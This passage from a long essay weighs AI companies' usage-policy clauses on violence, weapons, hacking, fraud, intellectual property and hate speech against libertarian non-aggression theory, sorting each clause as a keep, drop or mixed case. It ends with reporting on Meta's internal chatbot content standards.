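By this reasoning, a poem glorifying a past massacre isn't aggression, even if it's vile. Anthropic's ban on content that promotes, trivialises or glorifies "graphic violence, gore, sexual violence, or animal cruelty" is therefore a drop. Praise can also incite people, for instance if a speaker applauds last night's arson in front of a crowd carrying petrol to the next shop. That case would depend on how the dispute about incitement is resolved.

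Only Anthropic's policy mentions "material support", which it bans for organisations or individuals "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". A user who arranges a van for a planned bombing is helping with the attack, just as a getaway driver helps with a robbery. But a lawyer who uses Claude to draft a will for a member of an extremist group is not helping anyone to attack. The clause also covers people merely associated with hateful behaviour, who may never have threatened anyone.

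American law defines material support broadly. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even where the support was training in how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned in part that such help can free up a group's other resources for violence. Under Kinsella and Tinsley's test, a trainer who wants the group to stop fighting is not an accomplice.

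Rothbard also allows people to pay for some violence. In his example, Jones and his bodyguards pursue a gang that has attacked him, and other people may contribute money to the pursuit. Whether the money supports aggression depends on who started the fight and whether Jones harms bystanders. Anthropic's clause on material support is mixed, because it covers both direct help with attacks and help that has nothing to do with them.

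### Weapons

The policies differ on weapons. Google has no weapons clause, although its ban on instructions for obtaining illegal or regulated goods would cover some requests. Meta bans "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". OpenAI bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Anthropic has six clauses on weapons.

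Rothbard held in *The Ethics of Liberty* that everyone has an absolute right to bear arms, and that a gun owner commits a crime only by attacking or threatening someone with the gun. He found it odd that laws single out concealed weapons, since an openly carried gun is more useful for intimidation.

By the same reasoning, an engineer who designs a hunting rifle has not used force against anyone, and neither has a programmer who writes the software that guides a missile interceptor. Four of Anthropic's clauses are therefore drops: those on developing weapons in general, writing software to operate them, mounting them on drones or vehicles, and trading in them illegally. The last is a drop because a peaceful sale isn't aggression even where it is illegal. Meta's clause on guns is also a drop. The bans on violence already cover a user who says he wants a rifle to shoot his neighbour.

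*Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control* addresses the objection that this argument might seem to permit private nuclear bombs. It notes that a general ban on dangerous objects would have to include cars, knives and letter openers, then considers where to draw the line between a pistol and a nuclear bomb. It concludes that people may own any weapon they can use purely in defence. A bazooka qualifies because the person firing it can confine the damage to the people he aims at.

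Rothbard had used a similar test in 1963. A defender can aim a bow or a rifle at an attacker and nobody else, but a nuclear weapon kills everyone in the area. The only exception he allowed was the very rare case of a vast region inhabited entirely by criminals. He concluded that using or threatening to use such weapons is always a crime and that "their very existence must be condemned". He also counted germ warfare as a weapon of mass murder.

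This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his later demand that a threat be immediate and overt. A warhead locked in a bunker threatens nobody in particular today, and its owner might promise never to use it. The best reply is probably that such a weapon has almost no defensive use that spares innocent people. Somebody who builds a bomb that can destroy a city is preparing to kill innocent people or threaten them, unlike a rifle owner, who can respect everybody's rights.

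Rothbard's test does not exactly match the usual legal categories. He thought even conventional aerial bombs could not be aimed only at aggressors, but a modern guided bomb can hit a single building. Some chemical weapons, such as pepper spray, are also easy to aim.

Anthropic's clause on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is a keep, because it is mainly about weapons that kill indiscriminately. It also covers explosive devices, where the case for keeping it is weaker. OpenAI's single clause is mixed, since it applies the same rule to a hunting rifle and a nuclear bomb. Meta's clause on military uses is also mixed, because it covers biological and chemical weapons but also "nuclear industries or applications", which would include a power station.

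### A small chance of mass death

Anthropic's sixth weapons clause bans modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to change properties such as how deadly they are or how easily they spread. Scientists can have peaceful reasons to study such changes, such as preparing vaccines. When they do, the argument for a ban has to rest on the risk of an accident or of misuse by someone else.

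Nozick thought that people may sometimes forbid an activity that only might harm others, provided they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. His extreme example in *Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk* is a man whose only enjoyment in life is playing Russian roulette on other people with a gun of 100,000 chambers. Others may stop him, though perhaps they owe him compensation. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up his most profitable process but has other profitable ones. The same presumably goes for a virologist who can easily study something else.

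The duty to compensate also helps show whether a ban is worthwhile. If a ban harms the people it restricts more than the extra safety benefits the people it protects, the protected group will be unable or unwilling to pay the compensation, and the activity will continue.

Nozick gave no figure for how large a risk must be, and he admitted that he had not fully worked out his principle. In an invented example, an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, compared with 0.00001 for one pull of the trigger in Nozick's roulette. But in a world of 8 billion people, the average person's chance of dying from the experiment is only about 1 in 80 million, and the roulette victim's risk is 800 times as high. So the roulette is worse if only the risk to each individual matters, but the experiment is ten million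 times worse if the risks add up across people.

Nozick thought that small risks could add up. If many people punish suspected criminals by unreliable methods, they may together endanger everyone, even though each adds little to the danger. His difficulty was that nobody seems to have the right to decide which of them must stop. This difficulty doesn't arise with the experiment, because a single project creates the whole danger. The people at risk could also easily afford to compensate one laboratory. Nozick's approach therefore seems to support a ban, at least if the chance of a pandemic is real and not just imaginable.

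A stricter libertarian need not accept this. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick implicitly relied on a restricted rather than absolute conception of natural rights. Rothbard rejected remote risk as a reason for force altogether, calling it an excuse for aggression by the supposed defender.

Rothbard's example of alcohol is not a close match, though, because a drinker has to decide to commit a crime before anyone else suffers, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory can kill people without any further decision. But the clause is disputed, since Kinsella and Tinsley hold that aggression must be deliberate, and an accidental leak would be negligence on their view.

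### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| OpenAI | Terrorism or violence | Keep |
| OpenAI | Destruction or breach of another's system or property | Keep |
| OpenAI | Development, procurement or use of any weapon | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure | Keep |
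| Anthropic | Unauthorised access to critical systems | Keep |
| Anthropic | Interference with military bases | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Development of weapons in general | Drop |
| Anthropic | Software for testing or operating weapons | Drop |
| Anthropic | Weapons on drones and vehicles | Drop |
| Anthropic | Illegal trade in weapons | Drop |
| Anthropic | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosive devices | Keep |
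| Anthropic | Altering biological or chemical agents | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Inciting or promoting extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Material support | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Violence or intimidation | Keep |
| Anthropic | Glorifying graphic violence | Drop |
| Google | Violent extremism or terrorism | Keep |
| Google | Harm to infrastructure or services | Keep |
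| Google | Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Google | Violence or its incitement | Keep |
| Meta | Violence or terrorism | Keep |
| Meta | Harassment, abuse, threatening or bullying | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Military, nuclear and related uses | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Guns and illegal weapons | Drop |
| Meta | Operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery | Drop |
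| Meta | Content intended to incite or promote violence | Ambiguous (disputed) |

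## Hacking, fraud and intellectual property

A hacker who breaks into a firm's mail server uses the machine in ways its owner didn't agree to, even if he never threatens anyone. Bans on computer intrusion are therefore the clearest ones to keep after the bans on violence. *Why Spam is Trespass* (Kinsella, 2010) gives the example of the Zotob worm, which spread through Windows 2000 networks in August 2005. Kinsella regarded the people behind it as trespassers even though they acted remotely. He pointed out that this requires a theory of causation in which someone can invade property from a distance.

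An owner who consents to one use of a computer has not consented to every other use. In Kinsella's example, a user who downloads a free game or screensaver has not agreed to the spyware it secretly installs. Similarly, a shop that welcomes visits to its website has not agreed to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods the site with fake requests to bring it down.

All eight of Anthropic's clauses on breaking into computer systems are keeps. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company added this part of the policy because more capable AI agents had increased the risk of malware and large-scale attacks. The current version exempts security work if the user owns or runs the system, if the system's owner has authorised the work, or if it is part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. This exception follows the consent rule,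 but Anthropic also requires the exempt work to be legal, which the non-aggression principle does not.

Some of the wording goes further than the principle. Anthropic's clauses would forbid a victim from breaking into an attacker's server to halt an attack, although the principle allows force in self-defence. Meta's malware clause covers anything that could "overburden" a website and makes no exception for the website's owner. Read literally, it forbids an engineer from stress-testing her own site. Meta's clause is still a keep because it is mainly about malicious code.

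Anthropic's ban on bypassing other platforms' guardrails or terms covers some acts that violate the non-aggression principle and some that don't. A user who gets past a block to reach a website's server is using the server without permission. Reselling a concert ticket after promising not to only breaks a promise, and Rothbard would not enforce a bare promise.

### Spam

Kinsella thinks spam is trespass too, because an email makes physical things happen inside the recipient's computer. He compares sending an email to knocking on someone's door. A neighbour who comes to borrow a cup of sugar has the owner's implied permission, unless the owner has told her not to come or put up a sign. But a dozen neighbours have no implied permission to hold a sales meeting on the front lawn. Kinsella, who was getting about 300 spam emails a day in 2004, argued that spammers should assume nobody wants their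 emails.

He relies on *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*, an American case about a company that kept sending bulk email to CompuServe's computers after repeated demands to stop, and deliberately evaded CompuServe's defences. The court held that CompuServe had a viable claim for trespass.

Gil Guillory, a chemical engineer, disagreed in Mises Wire's *dissent on spam*. He often received unsolicited emails about used pumps, engineering courses and safety videos, and he saw no clear line between these and spam. He also thought spam had some economic value. Mises Wire's *The Spam Issue* concedes that spam may invade the property of server owners, who lose a lot of resources to it, but argues that private filters will deal with it better than a federal law.

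Libertarians could also disagree about whether trespass requires damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, a former employee had sent unwanted emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not trespass without evidence that the emails injured Intel's property or its legal interest in that property. The ruling did not change the remedies internet providers have against bulk commercial email. According to Stanford CIS's *Victory in Hamidi* (2003), the majority did not rule directly on free speech.

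Kinsella's argument depends mainly on consent. By his reasoning, someone trespasses if he keeps sending harmless emails after the recipient has told him to stop, just as he would if he kept crossing a lawn without hurting the grass. Consent is a better test than damage for a principle about ownership. But people rarely announce which emails they will accept, so the sender often has to guess. If sending one unwanted advertisement is trespass, so is sending another complaint to a councillor who has asked a resident to stop writing.

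The separate bans on spam in Anthropic's and Meta's policies are therefore disputed. AI companies have long grouped spam with fraud. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* quotes 2022 guidance in which OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended prohibiting harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (faking a grassroots campaign). Google lists spam with phishing and malware. Its clause is a keep because phishing and malware are plainly aggression and the heading is about the security of services.

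### An invoice, a diploma and a review

Suppose a swindler bills a dental practice for printer toner it never ordered, and the receptionist pays only because she thinks the practice owes the money. The swindler therefore holds the money without the practice's consent, which makes the fake invoice fraud.

Anthropic's clauses on fraudulent products and on scams, phishing and extortion are both keeps. OpenAI's clause on "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" is mixed, because people can deceive or impersonate others without taking anything from them. Meta's clause is also mixed, because it combines fraud with disinformation.

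Whether a forged diploma is fraud depends on how its owner uses it. A man who hangs a fake degree at home to impress visitors is lying to them, but he takes nothing from them. If he shows it to a hospital that hires only qualified pharmacists, he commits fraud, because the hospital pays him on a condition he knows he hasn't met. It's harder to say how much he must pay back, since the hospital did get some work out of him. The forger didn't cheat the buyer, who knew the diploma was fake, but he is an accomplice if he meant to help the buyer cheat an employer.

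Anthropic's clause on falsified documents, which also covers fake identity papers and currency, is mixed. Someone who buys groceries with a forged banknote takes the shopkeeper's goods by deceit, but a refugee who shows a border guard a forged passport takes nobody's property, at least according to libertarians who, like Rothbard, deny that a government rightfully owns anything.

A fake review is often just a lie rather than fraud. Suppose a café owner praises his own coffee under five invented names, and a tourist buys a cup because of the reviews and finds it dull. The tourist still got the coffee he paid for. Now suppose a seller uses fake reviews to claim that a phone charger passed a safety test it failed. A buyer who relied on that claim would not have got the product he agreed to pay for, so the seller would have defrauded him.

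The café owner might also write bad reviews of a rival café and cost it customers. Kinsella (2001) argued in *Against Intellectual Property* that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. If he is right, the rival has lost nothing that it owned. Meta's clause on fake reviews also covers other false online engagement, which would include bought followers, so it is mixed.

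### Predatory and manipulative practices

Anthropic bans "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including exploitation based on age, disability or economic situation. Its examples are pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection.

Pyramid schemes usually involve fraud, because the promoter promises returns that he knows cannot last. But a lender who charges 400% a year and states the rate clearly has deceived nobody. The borrower agreed to the loan, even if he was desperate and it was a terrible idea. A debt collector threatens force if he says he will smash a debtor's windows, but not if he is merely rude.

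The clause's references to age and disability also raise the issue of consent. If a salesman gets a man with severe dementia to sign away his house, the signature doesn't show that the man agreed. The salesman has taken property without consent, even if every word in the contract is true. The clause as a whole is mixed.

Anthropic also bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. This clause is a drop because it concerns how a product influences people and doesn't require a loss of property. For example, a shoe shop's website might claim that only two pairs are left when the warehouse is full. The customer hurries, pays the price shown and gets the shoes she chose. She could have made honesty about the stock a condition of the sale, but few shoppers do. If the shop lied about the shoes themselves, the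 fraud clauses would cover it.

OpenAI has a similar ban on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, but it appears in the sentence above the bullets, so it isn't in the count.

### Counterfeits

Unlike most people, Kinsella doesn't think of a counterfeit as a wrong against the brand. In his example, a failing hamburger chain takes the name of a better one, and a customer buys a burger because of the name. Kinsella thinks the customer can sue for fraud but the better chain cannot, because nobody has invaded its property. By the same reasoning, selling a fake designer handbag as genuine for $1,000 defrauds the buyer, but selling it for $20 to somebody who knows it is fake does not. Libertarians who accept trademark law, such as Tom Palmer, could say that both sales wrong the brand.

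Anthropic's clause on counterfeits also covers "illicitly acquired goods". The clause is mixed because these could be stolen bicycles, which still belong to their owners, or smuggled cigarettes, whose seller has only avoided a tax.

### Who can own an idea

Copyright gives the author of a book, film or program the exclusive right to copy it, and a patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using the invention. Libertarians disagree about whether these rights are property, even when they agree about theft and assault.

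Although he has practised patent law for over thirty years, Kinsella (2025) argues in *The Problem with Intellectual Property* for abolishing all intellectual property law. In *Against Intellectual Property*, he argues that people need rules about who owns a field because two farmers cannot both plant it as they like. If anyone could instantly conjure up a new lawnmower, taking a neighbour's wouldn't be theft. He argues that ideas are already like that, because a farmer who copies his neighbour's way of harvesting cotton leaves the neighbour with both the method and the cotton.

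A copyright lets a novelist stop strangers from printing the novel's words with their own paper and ink. The novelist gains partial control over other people's property just by writing a book. Kinsella concludes that intellectual property law violates the property rights of people who own physical things. On this view, enforcing a copyright against someone who never agreed to it is aggression.

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, by contrast, wrote in *Patents and Copyrights* that patent and copyright laws put into legal form "a man's right to the product of his mind", which she considered the basis of all property rights. Mossoff, in *Why Should Business Leaders Care about Intellectual Property*, interprets her as claiming that all property is at root intellectual, because even land and factories owe their value to somebody who first thought of it. On this view, a person who copies an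 invention without permission takes what its inventor produced.

Kinsella replies that making something doesn't make a person its owner. A smith who forges a sword from his own metal owns the sword because he already owned the metal. If he uses someone else's metal, he doesn't own the sword and may owe damages.

Kinsella also considers any time limit on these rights arbitrary, including the one the Ayn Rand Institute quotes Rand as favouring for copyright, the author's life plus fifty years. But he thinks rights without time limits would be worse, since nobody could build a house without permission from the heirs of whoever built the first hut. He mentions Andrew Galambos, a libertarian who reportedly put a nickel in a box whenever he said "liberty", as a royalty for the descendants of Thomas Paine.

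Rothbard took a position between these two. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he called patents and copyrights "completely different" in relation to the free market. He thought a seller could create something like copyright by reserving the right to copy. In an example that Kinsella quotes, Brown sells Green a mousetrap on the condition that Green doesn't sell replicas. Black then sees Green's mousetrap and copies it. Rothbard held that Black violates Brown's property, because he cannot acquire a greater title than Green had. Unlike this kind of copyright, a patent also binds someone who invents the same mousetrap independently.

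Kinsella answers that Black doesn't need title from Green, because Black looked at a mousetrap and then shaped his own materials. Kinsella also imagines two identical copies of a novel left on a park bench, one sold with the right to copy reserved and the other without. Whoever finds them can't tell which one he may copy.

This is a strong objection to Rothbard, who otherwise ties contractual duties to property a person has agreed to transfer. It is weaker against Rand, because she never accepted that property exists only to prevent conflicts over scarce things.

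The bans on infringement are therefore disputed. They would be keeps on Rand's view and mostly drops on Kinsella's. On Rothbard's view, a ban on copying a novel sold with the rights reserved would be a keep, but a ban on building a patented machine that the user invented independently would be a drop.

The disputed clauses include Anthropic's ban on infringing intellectual property, Meta's ban on violating "third-party rights", and Google's clause on the rights of others. Meta's newer Model API terms, which ConductAtlas archives, repeat the company's ban in nearly the same words. Google's clause also covers privacy, which libertarians disagree about too.

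Kinsella would still keep some protection for trade secrets. If an employee sells his employer's secret formula to a competitor, he breaks his contract. A competitor who persuaded him to do it is an accomplice.

The dispute also affects whom Meta's usage policy binds. Kinsella argues that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If he is right, a student who copies Llama 4 from a friend's laptop and never accepts the licence isn't bound by the policy.

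### Verdicts

| Company | Conduct the clause bans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deceit, fraud, scams, spam or impersonation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Intrusion, malware and denial-of-service attacks (eight clauses) | Keep |
| Anthropic | Fraud, scams, extortion and phishing | Keep |
| Anthropic | Fraudulent or deceptive products | Keep |
| Anthropic | Counterfeit or illicitly acquired goods | Ambiguous (mixed) |
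| Anthropic | Falsified documents and credentials | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Practices that exploit individuals | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Getting round other platforms' guardrails or terms | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Anthropic | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Drop |
| Anthropic | Spam | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Anthropic | Infringement of intellectual property | Ambiguous (disputed) |
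| Google | Spam, phishing or malware | Keep |
| Google | Frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | Keep |
| Google | Violating others' rights, including privacy and intellectual property | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Meta | Malware and interference with computer systems | Keep |
| Meta | Fraud or disinformation | Ambiguous (mixed) |
| Meta | Fake reviews and other false engagement | Ambiguous (mixed) |
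| Meta | Spam | Ambiguous (disputed) |
| Meta | Infringement of third-party rights | Ambiguous (disputed) |

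## Hate speech, harassment and insult

Hardly any libertarians would call a racist joke aggression, however vile, because it doesn't threaten anyone or take anything. The non-aggression principle therefore gives no ground for most bans on hateful or insulting content. Messages that also frighten the recipient are harder to classify.

Google has the broadest bans of the four companies. It prohibits "hatred or hate speech" without defining either, and a separate clause bans harassment and insults. Anthropic, which doesn't use the term "hate speech", bans promoting "hateful behavior", discriminating on grounds such as race or religion, and acts that "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". An earlier version of its policy, archived by ConductAtlas, banned promoting discrimination but not engaging in it. The current version bans both and adds caste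 and disability to the listed grounds.

OpenAI's policy has no clause on hate speech. The word "hate" appears once, in the ban on "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", and OpenAI used the same words in its October 2025 version. The motive makes no difference under the non-aggression principle, because an assault violates the victim's rights whatever the attacker thinks of him. Meta bans using Llama 4 for harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, and for discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and essential services. Meta's policy doesn't mention hate speech or insults.

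ChatGPT may still decline to write a racist joke. OpenAI publishes a separate framework, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and "Don't engage in abuse" among its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override some of the rules. If a user asks the model to roast him, OpenAI generally wants it to comply, despite its default policy against abuse. This resembles the consent question in the sorting, because insulting someone who asked for it doesn't wrong him.

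### Five requests

The table applies the four policies, on a plain reading of their wording, to five things a user might ask for.

| Request | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta (Llama 4) | Aggression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racist joke | Bans it | Probably bans it | Has no clause on it | Has no clause on it | No |
| An essay claiming that one ethnic group is inferior | Bans it | Probably bans it | Has no clause on it | Has no clause on it | No |
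| A cruel poem about a classmate | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it as part of harassment | Bans it as part of bullying | No |
| Hundreds of messages to someone who has asked the sender to stop | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it | Bans it | Libertarians could disagree |
| A message saying "we know where you live" | Bans it as intimidation | Bans it as intimidation | Bans it as a threat | Bans it as a threat | Usually |

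The essay might do more damage than the joke, because it could persuade an employer to turn people away. But on Rothbard's view the employer already had a right to turn them away, so the writer has only encouraged him to use it. If the essay ends by urging readers to burn the group's homes, it becomes incitement, which libertarians disagree about.

The poem can do serious harm if other pupils read it aloud in class. Takizawa, Maughan and Arseneault (2014), in *Adult Health Outcomes of Childhood Bullying Victimization*, followed British people born in 1958. Those who were frequently bullied as children had higher rates of depression and anxiety disorders at 45. Some of that bullying was presumably physical, so the study does not isolate the effect of words. Even if it did, the poem would not be force under the principle. The girl it mocks also can't leave, because the law requires her to attend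 school. Rothbard opposed compulsory schooling, so he could say that the real aggression is keeping her in the room.

The flood of messages raises the same issue as spam. Kinsella would presumably call it trespass, while libertarians who reject his argument would consider it only a nuisance. Social media complicates the issue because the messages sit on the platform's servers, which the platform may have allowed the sender to use, and the recipient owns only the phone that receives the notifications.

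Anthropic separately bans coordinating harassment or intimidation. This clause is mixed because it covers both a hundred people each sending a politician one rude email, which threatens nobody, and a hundred people surrounding her house and blocking the door, which is force. Anthropic's longer clause on shaming, bullying and intimidating people is mixed for the same reason as Google's clause on harassment and insults.

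### Where an insult becomes a threat

The non-aggression principle has to count some messages as threats even if they are true and don't mention force. Otherwise, people could threaten others without committing aggression by choosing their words carefully. A furniture shop could send "We know where you live" to a regular customer who forgot to enter her address. But if a witness in a murder trial gets the same message from an unknown number, with a photograph of his front door, he will reasonably take it as a threat to attack him.

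Sending a witness a photograph of his door is a threat because it gives him reason to fear what the sender will do. An insult can be far uglier without being a threat. Calling him a disgusting liar, for example, only expresses the sender's opinion of him.

American courts separate threats from angry talk in much the same way. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man at a rally said that if the army ever gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court treated this as political exaggeration, not a threat. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court held that a state may ban burning a cross with intent to intimidate, but recognised that people also burn crosses at rallies as a statement of belief. It also held that someone can make a punishable threat without meaning to carry it out.

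In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a musician hundreds of Facebook messages over about two years, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and she stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to show both that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening and that the man at least recklessly disregarded the risk that they would seem so.

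A libertarian could reasonably want different rules for different remedies. The musician is just as afraid whether the man is malicious or oblivious, which seems to be a good reason to let her make him stop, but it is a weaker reason to imprison him.

### The case that hate speech harms

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the view, assumed in the argument so far, that hate speech is a kind of offence. He asks readers to imagine a Muslim man walking down a street in New Jersey with his two young children. They pass a sign that tells people not to serve Muslims, speak to them or let them in, and his daughter asks him what it means.

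Waldron thought the sign attacks the family's dignity, by which he meant their standing as ordinary members of society. Most people can go to a shop or a school without wondering whether others will accept them there. Waldron called this confidence "assurance" and regarded it as a public good that everyone helps to supply, mostly without effort. The sign undermines that assurance and also shows other people who hate Muslims that they are not alone.

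Waldron was concerned with public and lasting attacks on people's standing. He compared them to pollution, where many small emissions can add up to a serious harm. He did not want the law to protect anyone's feelings, and would let a critic call Islam false and ridiculous even if this deeply wounded believers.

Several studies support the claim that targets of hate speech suffer more than hurt feelings. For *Evidencing the Harms of Hate Speech* (2016), Gelber and McNamara interviewed 101 members of Aboriginal and ethnic minority communities in Australia, who described exclusion as well as distress. Interviews like these show how people experience hate speech, but they can't measure how much of the distress comes from speech rather than other mistreatment.

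In *Immigrant Suicide Rates as a Function of Ethnophaulisms*, Mullen and Smyth (2004) found that immigrant groups in the United States that had attracted more hostile slurs had higher suicide rates, even after accounting for the rates in their countries of origin. The slurs may not have caused the deaths, because immigrants who are called cruel names are probably also refused jobs.

Müller and Schwarz (2021) have better evidence about cause in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*. They found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose in Germany, attacks on refugees increased more in places where people used social media heavily. To test whether social media was responsible, they looked at internet and Facebook outages and found that the link weakened during them. The attacks are plainly aggression, but whether the people who wrote the posts share the blame depends on the dispute about incitement.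 Most of them probably never asked anyone to attack a refugee.

### The libertarian reply

A libertarian can accept all of this evidence and still deny that hate speech is aggression. Assurance consists of what other people think and how they are likely to behave, and Rothbard held that nobody owns other people's thoughts. The sign in New Jersey calls for a boycott, and he held that people have a right to organise boycotts. Peaceful acts can also cause terrible distress. A man may lose sleep for months after his fiancée leaves him, but she has not violated his rights.

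The reply is weakest where hatred has recently led to violence. Suppose someone burned down the local mosque last month, and the sign now appears across the road from the ruins. The family may reasonably read it as a warning that their house is next. A libertarian who counts "we know where you live" as a threat because of its context must also consider the context here. Some hate speech would then be aggression, even if it names no victim or date. Rothbard's requirement that a threat be direct and immediate would exclude most such cases, possibly including some where people have good reason to be afraid.

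Kinsella's view of spam creates another difficulty. If an email is trespass because it physically affects a computer, abuse would seem to be trespass too, since it can cause physical effects such as a racing heart, and people surely own their bodies as fully as their laptops. A libertarian could answer that a threat counts as aggression because of the force behind it, and an insult has no force behind it. This is a better answer than saying that abuse works only because the listener understands it, which is also true of threats. The appeal to force excludes insults, but Kinsella would then need another reason to count harmless spam as trespass.

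The reply also depends on who owns the street. Rothbard wanted all streets to be private, so an owner could remove the sign or add more. If most owners were decent, the family might be safer than under a government that protects the sign, but if most weren't, the family would have no valid complaint under the non-aggression principle.

Google's ban on hate speech counts as a drop because other clauses in its policy already cover violence and intimidation. Waldron defends such bans on the ground that hate speech undermines its targets' assurance that they will be treated as equal members of society. That reason doesn't follow from the non-aggression principle, but Google can act on it without using force against anybody. It doesn't support the whole clause, however, because Google bans generating hate speech as well as distributing it, and an essay that stays on the user's laptop undermines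 nobody's assurance.

### Private discrimination

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter rejecting an applicant because she is Hindu. Anthropic and Meta both ban this use. Rothbard and Block would say the landlord has committed no aggression, because he owns the flat and has taken nothing from the applicant. They would say the same of a customer who avoids a shop because of its owner's religion. Few people want the law to punish that customer, and Rothbard and Block see no difference in principle between refusing to buy and refusing to sell.

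Discrimination can involve aggression in other ways. If the landlord has already decided to reject every Hindu but still charges Hindu applicants a $50 fee, he takes their money by deceit. A government that makes a bus company seat passengers by race uses force against the company and its passengers. *The Political Economy of Segregation* (Roback, 1986) found that streetcar companies in the American South often resisted segregation laws, partly because separate seating cost them money. Libertarians cite such cases as evidence that racists needed the state to impose segregation.

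Critics answer that private discrimination can survive without the state's help. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The gap varied widely between companies, so an applicant could often do better elsewhere. But competition hadn't removed it, and an applicant who never hears back doesn't know which companies to avoid.

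Some libertarians also make exceptions. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *Forbidden Grounds* (1992) against laws that ban discrimination by private employers in competitive markets, but he accepted that a business with a monopoly has a duty to serve everyone. Another legal scholar, David Bernstein, argued in *Context Matters* (2010) that white supremacists in the segregated South in effect ran a cartel, with the help of officials and the threat of violence. A hotel owner who wanted to serve Black guests risked attack. On that account, a federal ban on private discrimination was a defensible way to break up a system that relied on force.

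Bernstein's argument is persuasive, but it covers a particular time and place. It wouldn't justify a general rule against a landlord who acts alone and has plenty of competitors. Anthropic's and Meta's clauses on discrimination are therefore drops. A reader who thinks the applicant has suffered a serious wrong has good reason to prefer Feinberg's idea of harm to Rothbard's idea of aggression.

### Meta's internal chatbot standards

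Meta has also had private rules for what its own chatbots may say. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, though not necessarily preferable, when building and training the chatbots.

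Meta barred its chatbots from hate speech but allowed them to "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", though not to "dehumanize" them on the same basis. Jackson (2025) reported in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* that a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than White people", but could not call them brainless monkeys. *IA da Meta permitia conversas ‘sensuais’ com crianças e diálogos racistas*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, reproduces the model answer, which asserts the claim outright, cites average IQ scores and calls the result a fact.

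The two answers are alike under the non-aggression principle, because neither uses or threatens force. Waldron's argument doesn't clearly support Meta's distinction either. Most readers would recognise the comparison to monkeys as abuse, but some might believe the paragraph about IQ, which moves from a gap in average scores to a claim about how intelligent people are. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow such a passage. She told Reuters that producing this material is different from letting a user post it.

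Meta removed the passages that had allowed chatbots to flirt with children. But its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta had no comment on the race example, Global News reported. Meta also declined to release the updated document.

The changes that later became public mostly concerned minors. *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (The Decoder, 2025) described "interim changes" that limited which chatbot characters teenagers could talk to. *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* (Engadget) covered new guidelines for contractors on child sexual exploitation. *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (Mother Jones, 2026) used another leak to show how Meta wanted its chatbots to answer under-18s about sex, abortion and self-harm. Meta does not appear to have announced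 any change to the rule on demeaning statements.

Meta had already loosened its rules for what people post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compared the old and new rules and found that Meta had deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every reference to offline violence. The deleted words were close to Waldron's case for restricting hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called "recent elections" a catalyst for the changes, according to *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025).

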